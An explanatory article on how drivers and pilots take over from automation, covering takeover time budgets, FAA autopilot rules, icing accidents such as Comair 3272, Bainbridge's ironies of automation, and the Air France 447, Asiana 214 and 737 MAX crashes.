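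A car at 120 km/h covers 33.3 metres every second. The same article cites simulator tests by the team of Zhu Xichan, a former professor at Tongji University, in which drivers needed an average of 2.3 seconds between a prompt and effective control. In that time the car travels 77 metres. Braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, then takes

v²/2a = 33.3²/(2 × 7) ≈ 79 metres

The driver therefore needs 156 metres to stop, which is a time budget of 4.7 seconds before a stationary obstacle. If the system switches off 10 metres before the obstacle, she has 0.3 seconds, and would hit it at 112 km/h even if she braked at full force immediately.

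The lorry near Anshun was probably moving, and its speed makes a large difference. If it was doing 80 km/h, the gap was closing at 11.1 m/s, and ten metres gave the driver 0.9 seconds before impact. Braking fully at once would have barely avoided the crash, but a driver who took the average 2.3 seconds would have needed a gap of about 34 metres.

If the driver's account is right, the automation had failed to slow the car for some time before it disengaged, because a system that is keeping its distance should never let a car at 120 km/h get within ten metres of a slower lorry. In that case, an attentive driver might have seen the lorry getting too close. An alarm at the moment of disengagement would have come far too late to help.

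黄 reports that some people suspect driving automation systems switch off before a crash so that the driver gets the blame. The article gives no evidence of this, and the driver's own last-moment braking can also switch a system off, as it often did in ADAS-TO. The car's log could help show which happened if it recorded the braking and the switch-off precisely enough. At 120 km/h, a car travels less than three metres in a gap of 0.08 seconds.

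Late handoffs seem to be a recurring problem. In Zhu's tests, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between the prompt and the crash, and the average driver needed 0.6 seconds, or 20 metres, more. The article also describes a 2025 motorway crash involving an unnamed car, which warned of an obstacle, passed control to the driver about a second later, and crashed less than ten seconds after that. That figure is too imprecise to show whether the driver had enough time. Li Xiang, head of the carmaker Li Auto, said at a product launch that nearly half of crashes involving driving automation happen at the moment of takeover. He may be right, but the article gives no data for this. Difficult situations also cause both crashes and takeovers, so the figure wouldn't show that takeovers cause crashes.

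### Why the average is a poor safety margin

A distance of 156 metres is exactly enough to stop for a driver who responds in the average time. Slower drivers will hit the obstacle unless they can steer round it.

How many people that is depends on the spread. Suppose that response times average 2.3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, a spread invented for the example, and that they follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. The time within which a given share of drivers respond is then

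t = e^(0.712 + 0.491z)

where z is 1.645 for 95% of drivers, 2.326 for 99% and 3.090 for 99.9%. The distances below add the same 79 metres of braking.

| Drivers who respond in time | Response time allowed | Distance at 120 km/h | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 s (the average) | 156 m | 4.7 s |
| 95% | 4.6 s | 232 m | 7.0 s |
| 99% | 6.4 s | 292 m | 8.8 s |
| 99.9% | 9.3 s | 389 m | 11.7 s |

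A time budget based on the average takeover time is too short for 40% of drivers here. A driver who responds just half a second too late is 17 metres short of the distance she needs to stop, and hits the obstacle at 55 km/h.

Even if 99% of responses come in time, the other 1% could add substantially to the crash rate. If a car makes one urgent request every 10,000 miles and 1% of responses come too late, there will be one late response per million miles. The human driver in the earlier example had two crashes per million ordinary miles from all causes, so late responses alone could cause half as many crashes.

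Published averages may also leave out some of the worst cases. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) excluded trials in which the driver made no identifiable input after the request. This is reasonable in a study of how people take over, since there is nothing to time, but a safety margin has to allow for people who never respond.

Average reaction time also depends on the situation in which it is measured. 黄 cites a Tongji University study of drivers avoiding rear-end collisions. They took about 1.2 seconds to react when they started about 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and as long as 3 seconds when they started more than 2.5 seconds behind. Drivers in Gold's study also reacted later when they had more time. A designer who measures reactions in an emergency can't assume that drivers will respond as fast to an earlier, gentler request.

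According to the University of Southampton, Stanton therefore asks designers to accommodate "the full range of response times". This is relatively easy for planned handoffs, because a car with a good map can locate its exit well in advance. For an unexpected obstacle, sensor range limits how early the car can warn the driver. Zhu estimates that a ten-second warning at motorway speed would require the car to recognise an obstacle 300 to 400 metres ahead. An engineer at a carmaker told 黄 that only high-end lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) reaches 300 metres, and that its range falls to about 150 metres in extreme weather or at night.

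In the invented example, 300 metres is enough for about 99% of drivers. At 150 metres, a driver has only 2.1 seconds to respond before she must brake, and 47% of drivers are too slow. Bad weather would therefore make the warning both shorter and more necessary. The car could give the driver much more time by slowing down as its range shrinks. At 80 km/h, braking takes only 35 metres, so the same 150 metres leaves more than five seconds to respond.

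### Could the car adjust the warning to the driver?

If some drivers need more time than others, a car might estimate how long its driver will need on the current road and time its takeover request accordingly. Liang and colleagues propose such a rule. They call the time left after the driver's first deliberate input the takeover buffer, and try to determine how long it should be.

The study's 57 volunteers drove a simulator at 100 km/h in three densities of traffic while doing memory tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each volunteer received nine takeover requests, always seven seconds before a collision scene, and nobody crashed. In denser traffic, they braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. Harder memory tasks also brought them closer to a collision and made them feel less safe, but had no significant effect on how hard they braked or steered. Results were best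 with buffers of five to six seconds.

Because the budget was always seven seconds, a driver had a buffer of five or six seconds only if she responded within two seconds. The best results therefore came from the quickest responders, who may also have been more skilful or more alert. A slower driver given the same buffer wouldn't necessarily do as well. Liang and colleagues also conclude that longer buffers add little benefit, but no one in the experiment could have had a buffer of more than seven seconds.

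Their rule adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. A driver predicted to take two seconds would get 8.35 seconds to take over, and one predicted to take five seconds would get 10.3. Oddly, a driver predicted to take 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while one predicted to take 3.1 seconds would get only 8.4.

The researchers compared this rule with the budgets the volunteers said they would have preferred. Its average error was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget. Most people had wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of nine might have done as well. Nobody drove with the adaptive rule, which also requires the car to predict the takeover time in advance. If the prediction is too short, the rule shortens the budget for a driver who needs more time.

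To make such predictions, engineers want to measure how ready a driver is. Azimi and colleagues recorded the heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity and driving of 38 people in a simulator. The drivers held a conversation, did a spoken memory task or did nothing extra before they faced either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed car blocking a lane. The takeover, measured from the drivers' first input until they cleared the hazard, lasted about 15 seconds with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds with the crashed car. Neither the conversation nor the memory task changed these times significantly.

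These results don't show that distraction is harmless. Timing started at the first input, so it left out the time spent noticing and looking up, when distraction would be expected to do the most harm. Unlike a phone, neither task took the drivers' eyes off the road. The memory task may not have been much of a burden, since drivers rated their takeovers as less mentally demanding after it than after doing nothing. A longer manoeuvre also isn't necessarily worse, since the driver may be waiting for a pedestrian.

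The comparison shows that readiness is hard to reduce to a single score. A driver may be ready enough to steer around a parked car but not to respond to a pedestrian who might walk either way. To set the right time budget, the car would need information about the hazard as well as the driver, but it often requests a takeover because it can't interpret what is ahead.

A driver who sees fog ahead and decides to switch off the automation before she reaches it doesn't depend on any of these predictions. She has already noticed, looked, understood and chosen, so she only has to act and steady the car. If her steering took 40 seconds to settle, as it did in Leeds, then at 60 mph she should switch off at least two-thirds of a mile before the fog. If she first sees the fog from 200 metres away, she will reach it in about seven seconds at that speed.

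## When must pilots switch the autopilot on or off?

Airline pilots must keep the autopilot off close to the ground, and in some aircraft they must switch it off in ice. They must normally keep it on in closely spaced high-altitude traffic and for many landings in very poor visibility. Most of these rules are easy to follow because an instrument or an announcement shows when they apply. The rule about ice is harder to follow because a crew may not notice the ice, and the autopilot can make it harder to notice.

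### Too low for the autopilot

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, sets a minimum height for using the autopilot in each phase of an airline flight. Under its *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Autopilots* (2014), after take-off crews may not engage the autopilot below 500 feet, or below twice the aircraft's "altitude loss" if that is higher, unless the flight manual gives a lower certified limit. En route, the same minimum applies without that exception.

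The flight manual specifies the altitude loss, which is the height the aircraft would lose after an autopilot malfunction before the pilot recovered. In an invented example, a fault puts the aircraft into a descent of 50 feet per second. The aircraft loses 150 feet in the three seconds the pilot takes to recognise the fault and switch off the autopilot, and another 75 feet while levelling off steadily over the next three seconds. The altitude loss is therefore 225 feet. Twice that is 450 feet, so the 500-foot minimum applies. If the pilot took four seconds instead of three to recognise the fault and switch off the autopilot, the altitude loss would be 275 feet and the minimum would rise to 550 feet.

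The minimum height therefore gives the pilot time to take over, and setting it at twice the height lost allows for a slow pilot. A carmaker could set a minimum sight distance in the same way. At 120 km/h, the average driver in the last section needed 156 metres to take over and stop. Doubling that gives 312 metres, which would be enough for slightly more than 99% of drivers in the invented example. But the driver has no instrument that shows the car's current sight distance, as an altimeter shows a pilot the aircraft's height.

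On approach, the minimum also depends on what the pilot can see. Take an aircraft with an altitude loss of 60 feet and a decision height of 200 feet, the point at which the crew must have the runway environment in sight or abandon the approach:

- Normally, the crew must disengage the autopilot by 150 feet, which is 50 feet below the decision height. (Twice the altitude loss would be only 120 feet, and the higher figure applies.)
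- In poor weather, once the crew has suitable visual references, the limit is the altitude loss plus 50 feet, or 110 feet.
- In good weather, the limit is the altitude loss itself, 60 feet, because it is more than the 50-foot floor.

The last two limits apply only while the autopilot is following both a lateral and a vertical path. The FAA says it allows the lower heights because the pilot can recognise a deviation immediately by looking outside.

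The FAA's *OpSpec/LOA C071, Autopilot Minimum Use Altitudes/Heights (MUH)* (2014) explains how airlines must apply the rule. It sets minimum heights at which a crew may first engage the autopilot after take-off or an abandoned landing, and at which the crew must disengage it en route or on approach. Crews must complete training first, and may engage the autopilot only if it is fully operational.

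The FAA has relaxed these limits over time, partly for safety reasons. An advisory group argued in the 1990s that using the autopilot sooner after take-off would free pilots to keep track of what was happening inside and outside the aircraft. From 1997 the FAA let individual airlines engage it below 500 feet, and in 2014 it wrote the autopilot's certified limits into the rule. The FAA can still set a minimum height above the one in the manual, but not below it. Hand flying is the fallback when the autopilot fails, but it takes attention that the pilot may need for something else.

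### When the autopilot must be on

In much of the world's high-altitude airspace, controllers separate aircraft vertically by 1,000 feet instead of 2,000. Aircraft need automatic altitude control to fly there. Crews normally leave it engaged in level flight but may take over in conditions such as turbulence.

In the thickest fog, pilots may see the runway only a moment before touchdown, or not at all. Airlines therefore usually require an automatic approach below a certain visibility, and often an automatic landing, unless the crew has an approved alternative such as a head-up display. The minimum heights for autopilot use do not apply to an approved automatic landing.

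A pilot in fog has to switch the automation on, whereas a driver in fog may need to switch it off, because the two systems use different sensors. Automatic landing has traditionally relied on an instrument landing system, which guides the aircraft with radio beams from the ground. Fog blocks the pilot's view but hardly affects the beams. In a car that relies on cameras, fog obscures the road for both the driver and the automation.

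If two airliners come too close, the collision-avoidance system on board issues a command to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. On many aircraft, the pilot must then switch off the autopilot and follow the command by hand within seconds, although some newer airliners can follow it automatically. These duties at high altitude, in fog and after a collision-avoidance command are standard airline practice, but the details vary between operators and aircraft.

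The rules on ice have varied even more. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) describes an autopilot ban for one turboprop, the Embraer EMB-120, from 1996. It covered only "supercooled large droplets", unusually big drops that stay liquid below freezing and can freeze on parts of the wing that the deicing equipment doesn't protect. Steenblik (2001), in *EMB-120 Icing AD Doesn't Go Far Enough*, reports a broader FAA directive for the same aircraft.

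| Condition | Required action | How the pilot knows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after take-off | Keep the autopilot off until the minimum height | Altimeter | FAA |
| Approach without automatic landing | Switch off by the minimum height | Altimeter and view outside | FAA |
| Large-droplet icing in an EMB-120 (1996) | Switch off | Visual signs of the ice | NTSB |
| Any detected ice on an EMB-120 (June 2001) | Switch off and start the deicing boots | Visible ice or a detector light | Steenblik |
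| Closely spaced high-altitude traffic | Normally keep on | Altitude and airspace | Standard practice |
| Landing in very low visibility | Usually keep on | Reported runway visibility | Standard practice |
| Collision-avoidance command | Switch off on many aircraft | Spoken alert and display | Standard practice |

### Comair Flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, Comair Flight 3272, an EMB-120, crashed near Monroe, Michigan, on its way into Detroit, killing all 29 people on board. The autopilot was flying as the aircraft descended through cloud. The NTSB found that the wings had probably collected a thin, rough layer of ice in the last five minutes. When researchers recreated the conditions in an icing tunnel, the ice was no more than a quarter of an inch thick, had a texture like sandpaper and was often hard to see.

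The crew had accepted air traffic control's instruction to slow to 150 knots but had not extended the flaps, which would have given the wings more lift at low speed. Controllers then told them to turn left, and the autopilot began the turn. The ice had reduced the lift unevenly, so the aircraft kept rolling left past the bank angle the autopilot had commanded. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to compensate and trimmed the nose up to hold altitude as the speed fell.

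A pilot flying by hand would have had to push the wheel steadily to the right during a left turn, which feels wrong. With the autopilot on, the pilots' only cue was the wheel's movement, which was no more than 10 degrees until about eight seconds before the upset. The NTSB thought that a light grip on the wheel might have revealed the movement, but not the growing force behind it.

The autopilot disconnected when the bank passed its 45-degree limit, which ended its push to the right. In less than two seconds, the wheel went from 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left and the aircraft rolled to about 140 degrees, nearly upside down. The pilots responded within a second. The cockpit recording ended 16 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

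The alarms came too late to help. A clean EMB-120 wing stalls when it meets the air at about 18 degrees, and the stall warning starts at 10. But tunnel data showed that a wing section with thin, rough ice and a small ridge could stall at 5 or 6 degrees, before the warning. A separate bank alarm, set at 50 degrees, sounded about five seconds after the autopilot had disconnected. The NTSB proposed an alarm that would sound when the aircraft first banked more steeply than the autopilot is allowed to command. That would have given the crew roughly eight seconds or more.

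Another EMB-120 crew fared better in ice. The pilots of Westair Flight 7233 felt the aircraft shudder and disengaged the autopilot themselves, before the aircraft had banked steeply. Their hands were already on the wheel when the worst rolling began, and they regained control after the aircraft had rolled back and forth several times and dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude. They had also switched on the deicing boots, which the Comair crew apparently had not done. These are rubber strips along the front edges of the wings that inflate to crack off the ice.

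The NTSB concluded that the Comair pilots would likely have noticed the change and avoided losing control if they had been flying by hand. This is plausible, but the NTSB did not mention the autopilot in its statement of the probable cause. It blamed the FAA for inadequate icing standards, for failing to ensure that US airlines adopted an approved deicing procedure, and for not requiring adequate minimum speeds. It listed the crew's decision to fly so slowly with the flaps retracted and Comair's unclear guidance on speed as contributing factors.

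Hand flying doesn't always protect a crew in ice either. The FAA's *Comair Flight 3272, N265CA* describes six earlier icing incidents involving EMB-120s. In one, at Clermont-Ferrand in 1991, the captain disconnected the autopilot to slow the descent. The speed then fell to 150 knots, the stall warning activated, and the aircraft rolled and lost about 1,000 feet. The autopilot couldn't have been masking the effects of ice by then, unless the crew had switched it back on.

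### Should crews always fly by hand in ice?

In 1998 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require all turboprop airliner crews to disengage the autopilot whenever they switch on the anti-ice systems. The FAA had already banned the autopilot in icing on the ATR 42 and ATR 72, just over two weeks after an ATR 72 crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994. It later allowed operators to use the autopilot again if they modified the aircraft or adopted alternative procedures and training.

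Embraer had suggested a milder measure for the EMB-120, a half-bank mode that makes the autopilot turn less steeply. The NTSB considered it unreliable because the mode cancels itself when the autopilot moves to another phase of the approach, and a busy crew would have to remember to select it again.

The FAA continued to deal with the problem one aircraft at a time. More than a decade later, *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing*, an article in the aviation magazine AIN, found that the FAA had never considered making the recommendation a general regulation, though it had banned autopilot use in icing on the Cessna Caravan in 2006. AIN counted five accidents in which an autopilot suddenly disconnected in icing. The accidents killed 162 people, and AIN asked why the Caravan rule shouldn't apply to other aircraft.

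An FAA circular for pilots, since cancelled, warned that an autopilot can mask the effects of ice and suggested that they periodically disengage it and fly by hand. If the workload made that undesirable, they should watch closely for abnormal trim or an unusual attitude. The circular left the decision to the crew. An airline pilot told AIN that a mandatory rule could have unintended consequences, because flying in ice can be extremely demanding and the autopilot is there to reduce the workload.

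The FAA's earlier decisions relied heavily on pilots to notice a problem. According to the NTSB, FAA certification staff attributed the six incidents before the Comair crash to the crews' failure to switch on the deicing boots. The FAA apparently believed that the EMB-120 was safe in ice as long as crews used the boots. But in several of those incidents, crews had looked for ice and either seen none or judged it too slight to matter.

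The FAA used similar reasoning in a dispute about the Boeing 747. In December 1991, the autopilot of a cargo 747 rolled the aircraft so gradually that the crew noticed only when they checked their instruments for another reason. The aircraft banked past 90 degrees and lost about 10,000 feet before they recovered. The NTSB asked for bank alarms on all 747s. The FAA declined in 1997, arguing that such events happened less often than the design goal of one per 100,000 flight hours. That goal assumed that pilots would monitor their instruments and catch the rare events that did occur. Parasuraman and Riley, whom the NTSB quotes, had warned that slow rolls can go undetected until the wings are nearly vertical.

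Accident reports can't show whether a general rule requiring hand flying in ice would make flying safer because, like the Tesla crash files, they leave out uneventful trips. If hand flying prevented one loss of control in every million encounters with ice, the rule would help only if the extra workload caused fewer than one equally serious accident per million encounters.

### The 2001 directive and the 2006 exception

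In March 2001, another Comair EMB-120 lost speed over West Palm Beach, Florida. According to Thurber's *Icing- and Autopilot-related Incidents*, the autopilot kept raising the nose as the speed fell, then suddenly disconnected. The aircraft dropped from 17,000 to 10,000 feet and suffered substantial damage to its tail.

Investigators learned that Comair's EMB-120 pilots often rested a leg against the trim wheel to feel the autopilot raising the nose. In this incident the wheel would have turned about 1.3 times. The habit replaced some of the feedback that pilots lose when the autopilot is flying, but it was not a reliable safeguard.

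In June 2001, the FAA banned the use of the autopilot in icing conditions on all EMB-120s. Airlines had to install a cockpit placard telling pilots to switch the autopilot off and the deicing boots on whenever they saw ice or the ice detector lit up. Steenblik reports that the pilots' union, ALPA, wanted a broader rule that required crews to disengage the autopilot on entering icing conditions, on seeing the first ice or when the detector lit up, whichever happened first. ALPA supported the ban only as an interim measure until Embraer redesigned the autopilot. It also suggested a warning before the autopilot disconnects.

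Five years later, an American Eagle Saab 340 lost 5,000 feet after its autopilot shut off in ice during the climb from San Luis Obispo, California. The NTSB again asked the FAA to make turboprop crews fly by hand in icing conditions, but this time with an exception for "intermittent periods of high workload" (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). It also asked for ice detectors and changes to the stall protection on Saab 340s.

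The exception answers the airline pilot's objection, but it may remove the protection when a crew most needs it. In the last minutes of Flight 3272, the pilots were handling turns, descents and speed changes, along with checklists and calls to the airline. The NTSB thought that this activity, with the autopilot on, could have kept them from noticing that the aircraft was performing worse. Under the exception, the pilots could reasonably have called this a period of high workload and left the autopilot on.

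The NTSB's safety alert *Flying in Icing Conditions* warns pilots that continuous use of the autopilot can hide a build-up of ice. A crew that flies by hand from time to time may feel the change in the controls, but only if it does so after the ice has begun to affect the handling and before the autopilot disconnects.

### What a workable duty needs

A pilot can follow a duty to switch automation off only if the duty is triggered by something the pilot can observe. The proposals on icing used very different triggers, and not all of them would have helped the crew of Flight 3272.

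| Trigger | What the crew must judge | Would it have applied to Flight 3272? |
|---|---|---|
| Large-droplet icing (1996) | The kind of icing, from its visible signs | Probably not recognised |
| Anti-ice systems on (proposed in 1998) | Temperature and visible moisture | Yes, about six and a half minutes before the upset |
| Detected ice (June 2001) | Whether ice is visible or the light is on | Doubtful, since the ice was hard to see and the aircraft had no detector |
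| Icing conditions, except in high workload (proposed in 2006) | The weather and their own workload | Unclear |

The 1996 rule was already in Comair's manuals when the aircraft crashed, but pilots often can't tell which kind of icing they are in. The NTSB pointed out that they can't distinguish a 40-micron droplet from a 100-micron one. The FAA had manufacturers describe visible signs of large droplets, but the descriptions were based on very limited testing, and the NTSB doubted that the signs would appear in every case.

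The 1998 proposal had a much better trigger. Comair's manual defined icing conditions as a temperature of 5°C or below with visible moisture, such as cloud, rain or snow. The crew could check both, and did so when they turned on the windshield and propeller heating during the descent checklist. If they had also switched off the autopilot then, they would have been flying by hand before the ice had any measurable effect. But these conditions are very common in winter, so crews would often have to fly by hand when there was no dangerous ice.

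A rule telling the commuter to switch the automation off in any fog would involve the same compromise, because she would have to drive many miles that the automation could handle.

A duty also needs a procedure that everyone accepts. Before the crash, airlines told EMB-120 crews to let a quarter to half an inch of ice build up before inflating the boots. The industry feared "ice bridging", in which the ice bends around the inflated boot instead of breaking, leaving a shell that the boot can't remove. In April 1996, Embraer revised its manual to tell crews to inflate the boots at the first sign of ice. Comair thought the change might be unsafe and didn't adopt it, and the FAA inspector responsible for the airline never received the revision.

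Tests after the crash found no evidence of bridging on the EMB-120. With the change to immediate use, crews no longer had to estimate how thick the ice on a wing was, sometimes at night. The FAA concluded more generally that safety shouldn't depend on procedures "heavily reliant on qualitative judgment". By that standard, both the 1996 rule on droplets and the 2006 exception for workload are weak.

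Training helps crews carry out a procedure, but it doesn't alert them to ice they haven't noticed. Comair's pilots had practised recovering from extreme attitudes, and the NTSB could not determine whether any version of that training would have saved them. After a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, the NTSB asked for more realistic practice, with stalls that are fully developed, are unexpected and "involve autopilot disengagement" (NTSB, *Colgan Recommendations*, 2022). Such practice would prepare pilots for a sudden takeover, like the one the Air France 447 crew faced, but would not help them avoid one.

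Brazil, where the EMB-120 is built, also banned use of the aircraft's autopilot in icing in 2001, then lifted the ban for aircraft with a low-speed alarm. The FAA required such an alarm in a later directive. The directive's summary doesn't mention the autopilot ban, but it describes a new placard that tells crews to start the deicing boots when they detect ice.

This kind of alarm responds to the loss of speed, so it works even if the crew doesn't notice the ice. Flight 3272 slowed from about 166 to 156 knots in 11 seconds. After the crash, the FAA adopted a minimum speed of 160 knots for icing conditions. If the plane's speed fell steadily, an alarm set at that minimum would have sounded about 18 seconds before the autopilot disconnected. The NTSB's simulator tests suggested that the pilots could have prevented the loss of control at any point up to the disconnection by lowering the nose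 to reduce the wing's angle to the air.

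## What happens when pilots have to take over, and does it apply to drivers?

Pilots take control from the autopilot on most flights and almost always do it well, because they choose the moment. They get into trouble when the automation stops unexpectedly or does something they don't understand. Drivers have the same weaknesses, and they usually have less time to react and far less training. Unlike pilots, though, they can often stop the car.

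### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and often has to do it when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but automation tends to leave them with less skill and a heavier workload.

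Skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to keep correcting. The readings then swing up and down, and the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own actions. The drivers in the Leeds simulator also steered unsteadily after a takeover, but lost skill can't explain it because the automation had been driving for only a few minutes.

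An operator who hasn't been in control also lacks a feel for what is going on. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. Someone who has to take over immediately acts on much less information.

Watching the automation doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something that rarely changes. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. There is more to look at on a motorway than on a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly to the commuter's forty-minute drive.

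Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impractical. She thought practice was not enough for failures that leave only seconds to respond. In those cases, she argued, the system itself must respond reliably, and if it can't, nobody should build it where a failure would be unacceptable. Her example of a fast process was a nuclear reactor, and she put aircraft among the slower ones. Judged only by the time available to respond, a car on a motorway is closer to the reactor than to an aircraft.

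Her "final irony" was that the most successful automation may require the most training, because operators rarely have to intervene. Drivers who have to take over only once every few years get almost no practice, and carmakers don't train them in simulators.

### Air France 447: the autopilot disconnects

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust.

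The aircraft began to roll to the right. The pilot flying took over, moved his sidestick sharply from side to side and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The other pilot told him several times to descend. The speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds, but within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the flying pilot's inputs had taken the aircraft outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. It climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the ocean, killing everyone on board. The recordings ended 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

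The crew needed to hold a safe pitch and thrust while they worked through the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilots recognised that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for that procedure. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither mentioned it. The warning then stopped because the system treated its measurements as invalid when the indicated speed was very low. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

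French investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, attributed the pilot's excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". A lack of training made this worse. The two co-pilots had nearly 9,500 flying hours between them, but neither had practised hand flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude.

Four minutes is far longer than any time budget a driver is likely to have, but the pilots lost control in the first minute and never understood that they were stalling. A driver who swerves on hearing an alarm can likewise lose control in the first second, even with a generous time budget.

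### Asiana 214: the throttle that was only partly on

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was training to captain the 777, with an instructor beside him. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was well above its intended path when it was five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot selected the autopilot's "flight level change" mode. The aircraft began to climb instead, because it was below the altitude set on the autopilot, which was 3,000 feet according to AIN's *Asiana 214*.

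The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into "hold", a mode in which it doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the correct speed, 137 knots, but slowing rapidly. Its engines were idling, and it was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700, fast enough to lose 500 feet in 25 seconds. At about 200 feet, the crew realized they were too low and slow, but they didn't try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

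Boeing included the hold mode so that a pilot could adjust the thrust without first disengaging the automatic throttle, according to Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident. But FlightGlobal reports that the Asiana pilot was "astonished" that the throttle had not maintained the speed, and that other pilots of the 777 and the newer 787 had misunderstood the system in similar ways.

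The pilot's mistake was mode confusion. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied it in airline cockpits in the 1990s, showed that a pilot can make this error by doing something that would be correct in another mode. It becomes more likely when the system can change modes without a direct command, for instance on reaching a selected altitude, because the pilot may lose track of the mode. The Asiana pilot did move the thrust levers himself, but he didn't realise that this would stop the throttle from controlling speed.

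The same thing can happen in a car when a driver nudges the wheel and accidentally switches off the automatic steering, as one of the interviewed Tesla owners did. If cruise control stays on, the car still holds its speed, and the driver can easily believe that it is still steering too.

The NTSB's full report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), called for a simpler design and better training. It also said Asiana should reinforce the rule that pilots call out changes to the autopilot settings. The pilot hadn't announced "flight level change", and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps. Most drivers have nobody to announce a change to, so the car has to make the change obvious.

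The crash also supports Bainbridge's concern about practice. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet, according to an investigator's slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors*. A pilot descending at 700 feet a minute would then fly by hand for less than a minute and a half before landing. The NTSB thought the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had flown by hand more during his training.

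### The 737 MAX: what Boeing assumed pilots would do

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved a function called MCAS, which operated only when the autopilot was off. If a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later.

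The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, based on preliminary data. When the plane took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The crew raised it, but MCAS lowered it again more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew didn't fully counter the last few movements. All 189 people on board died.

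A different crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. They worked out that the aircraft was adjusting its own tail and used two cutout switches to stop it. The captain switched the automatic adjustment back on once, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, on 10 March 2019, also discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the tail was still set to push the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Data from about half a minute before impact suggest the switches were back on. The crew made two brief adjustments, and five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again. All 157 people on board died.

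Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted MCAS movement, act immediately to reduce the force on the controls and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. It tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. But it didn't simulate the sensor fault, so the pilots didn't also have to deal with the shaking column or the conflicting speed and altitude readings.

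The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. FAA guidance had allowed such assumptions about how pilots would respond. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would" (AIN, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019).

A small error in such an assumption can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault occurs once every million flight hours. If 999 out of 1,000 crews respond correctly, the fault will cause a crash once every billion hours. If only 900 do, it will cause one every 10 million hours, which is 100 times as often.

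Carmakers make the same kind of assumption at Level 2, where safety depends on the driver being able to correct the automation. A carmaker might test whether drivers can do this by giving alert volunteers a single steering fault on an empty track. Drivers would probably do worse if a chime was sounding, a lorry was in the next lane and they weren't expecting a fault.

### Which skills fade?

Bainbridge's warning about skill needs some qualification, because some skills last much longer than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two said that they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director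 shows the pilot which way to steer.)

The researchers counted the significant errors pilots made while flying with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well. During arrivals without the autopilot or flight director, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on seven. With full automation, they missed the speed on four, but the difference was not statistically significant.

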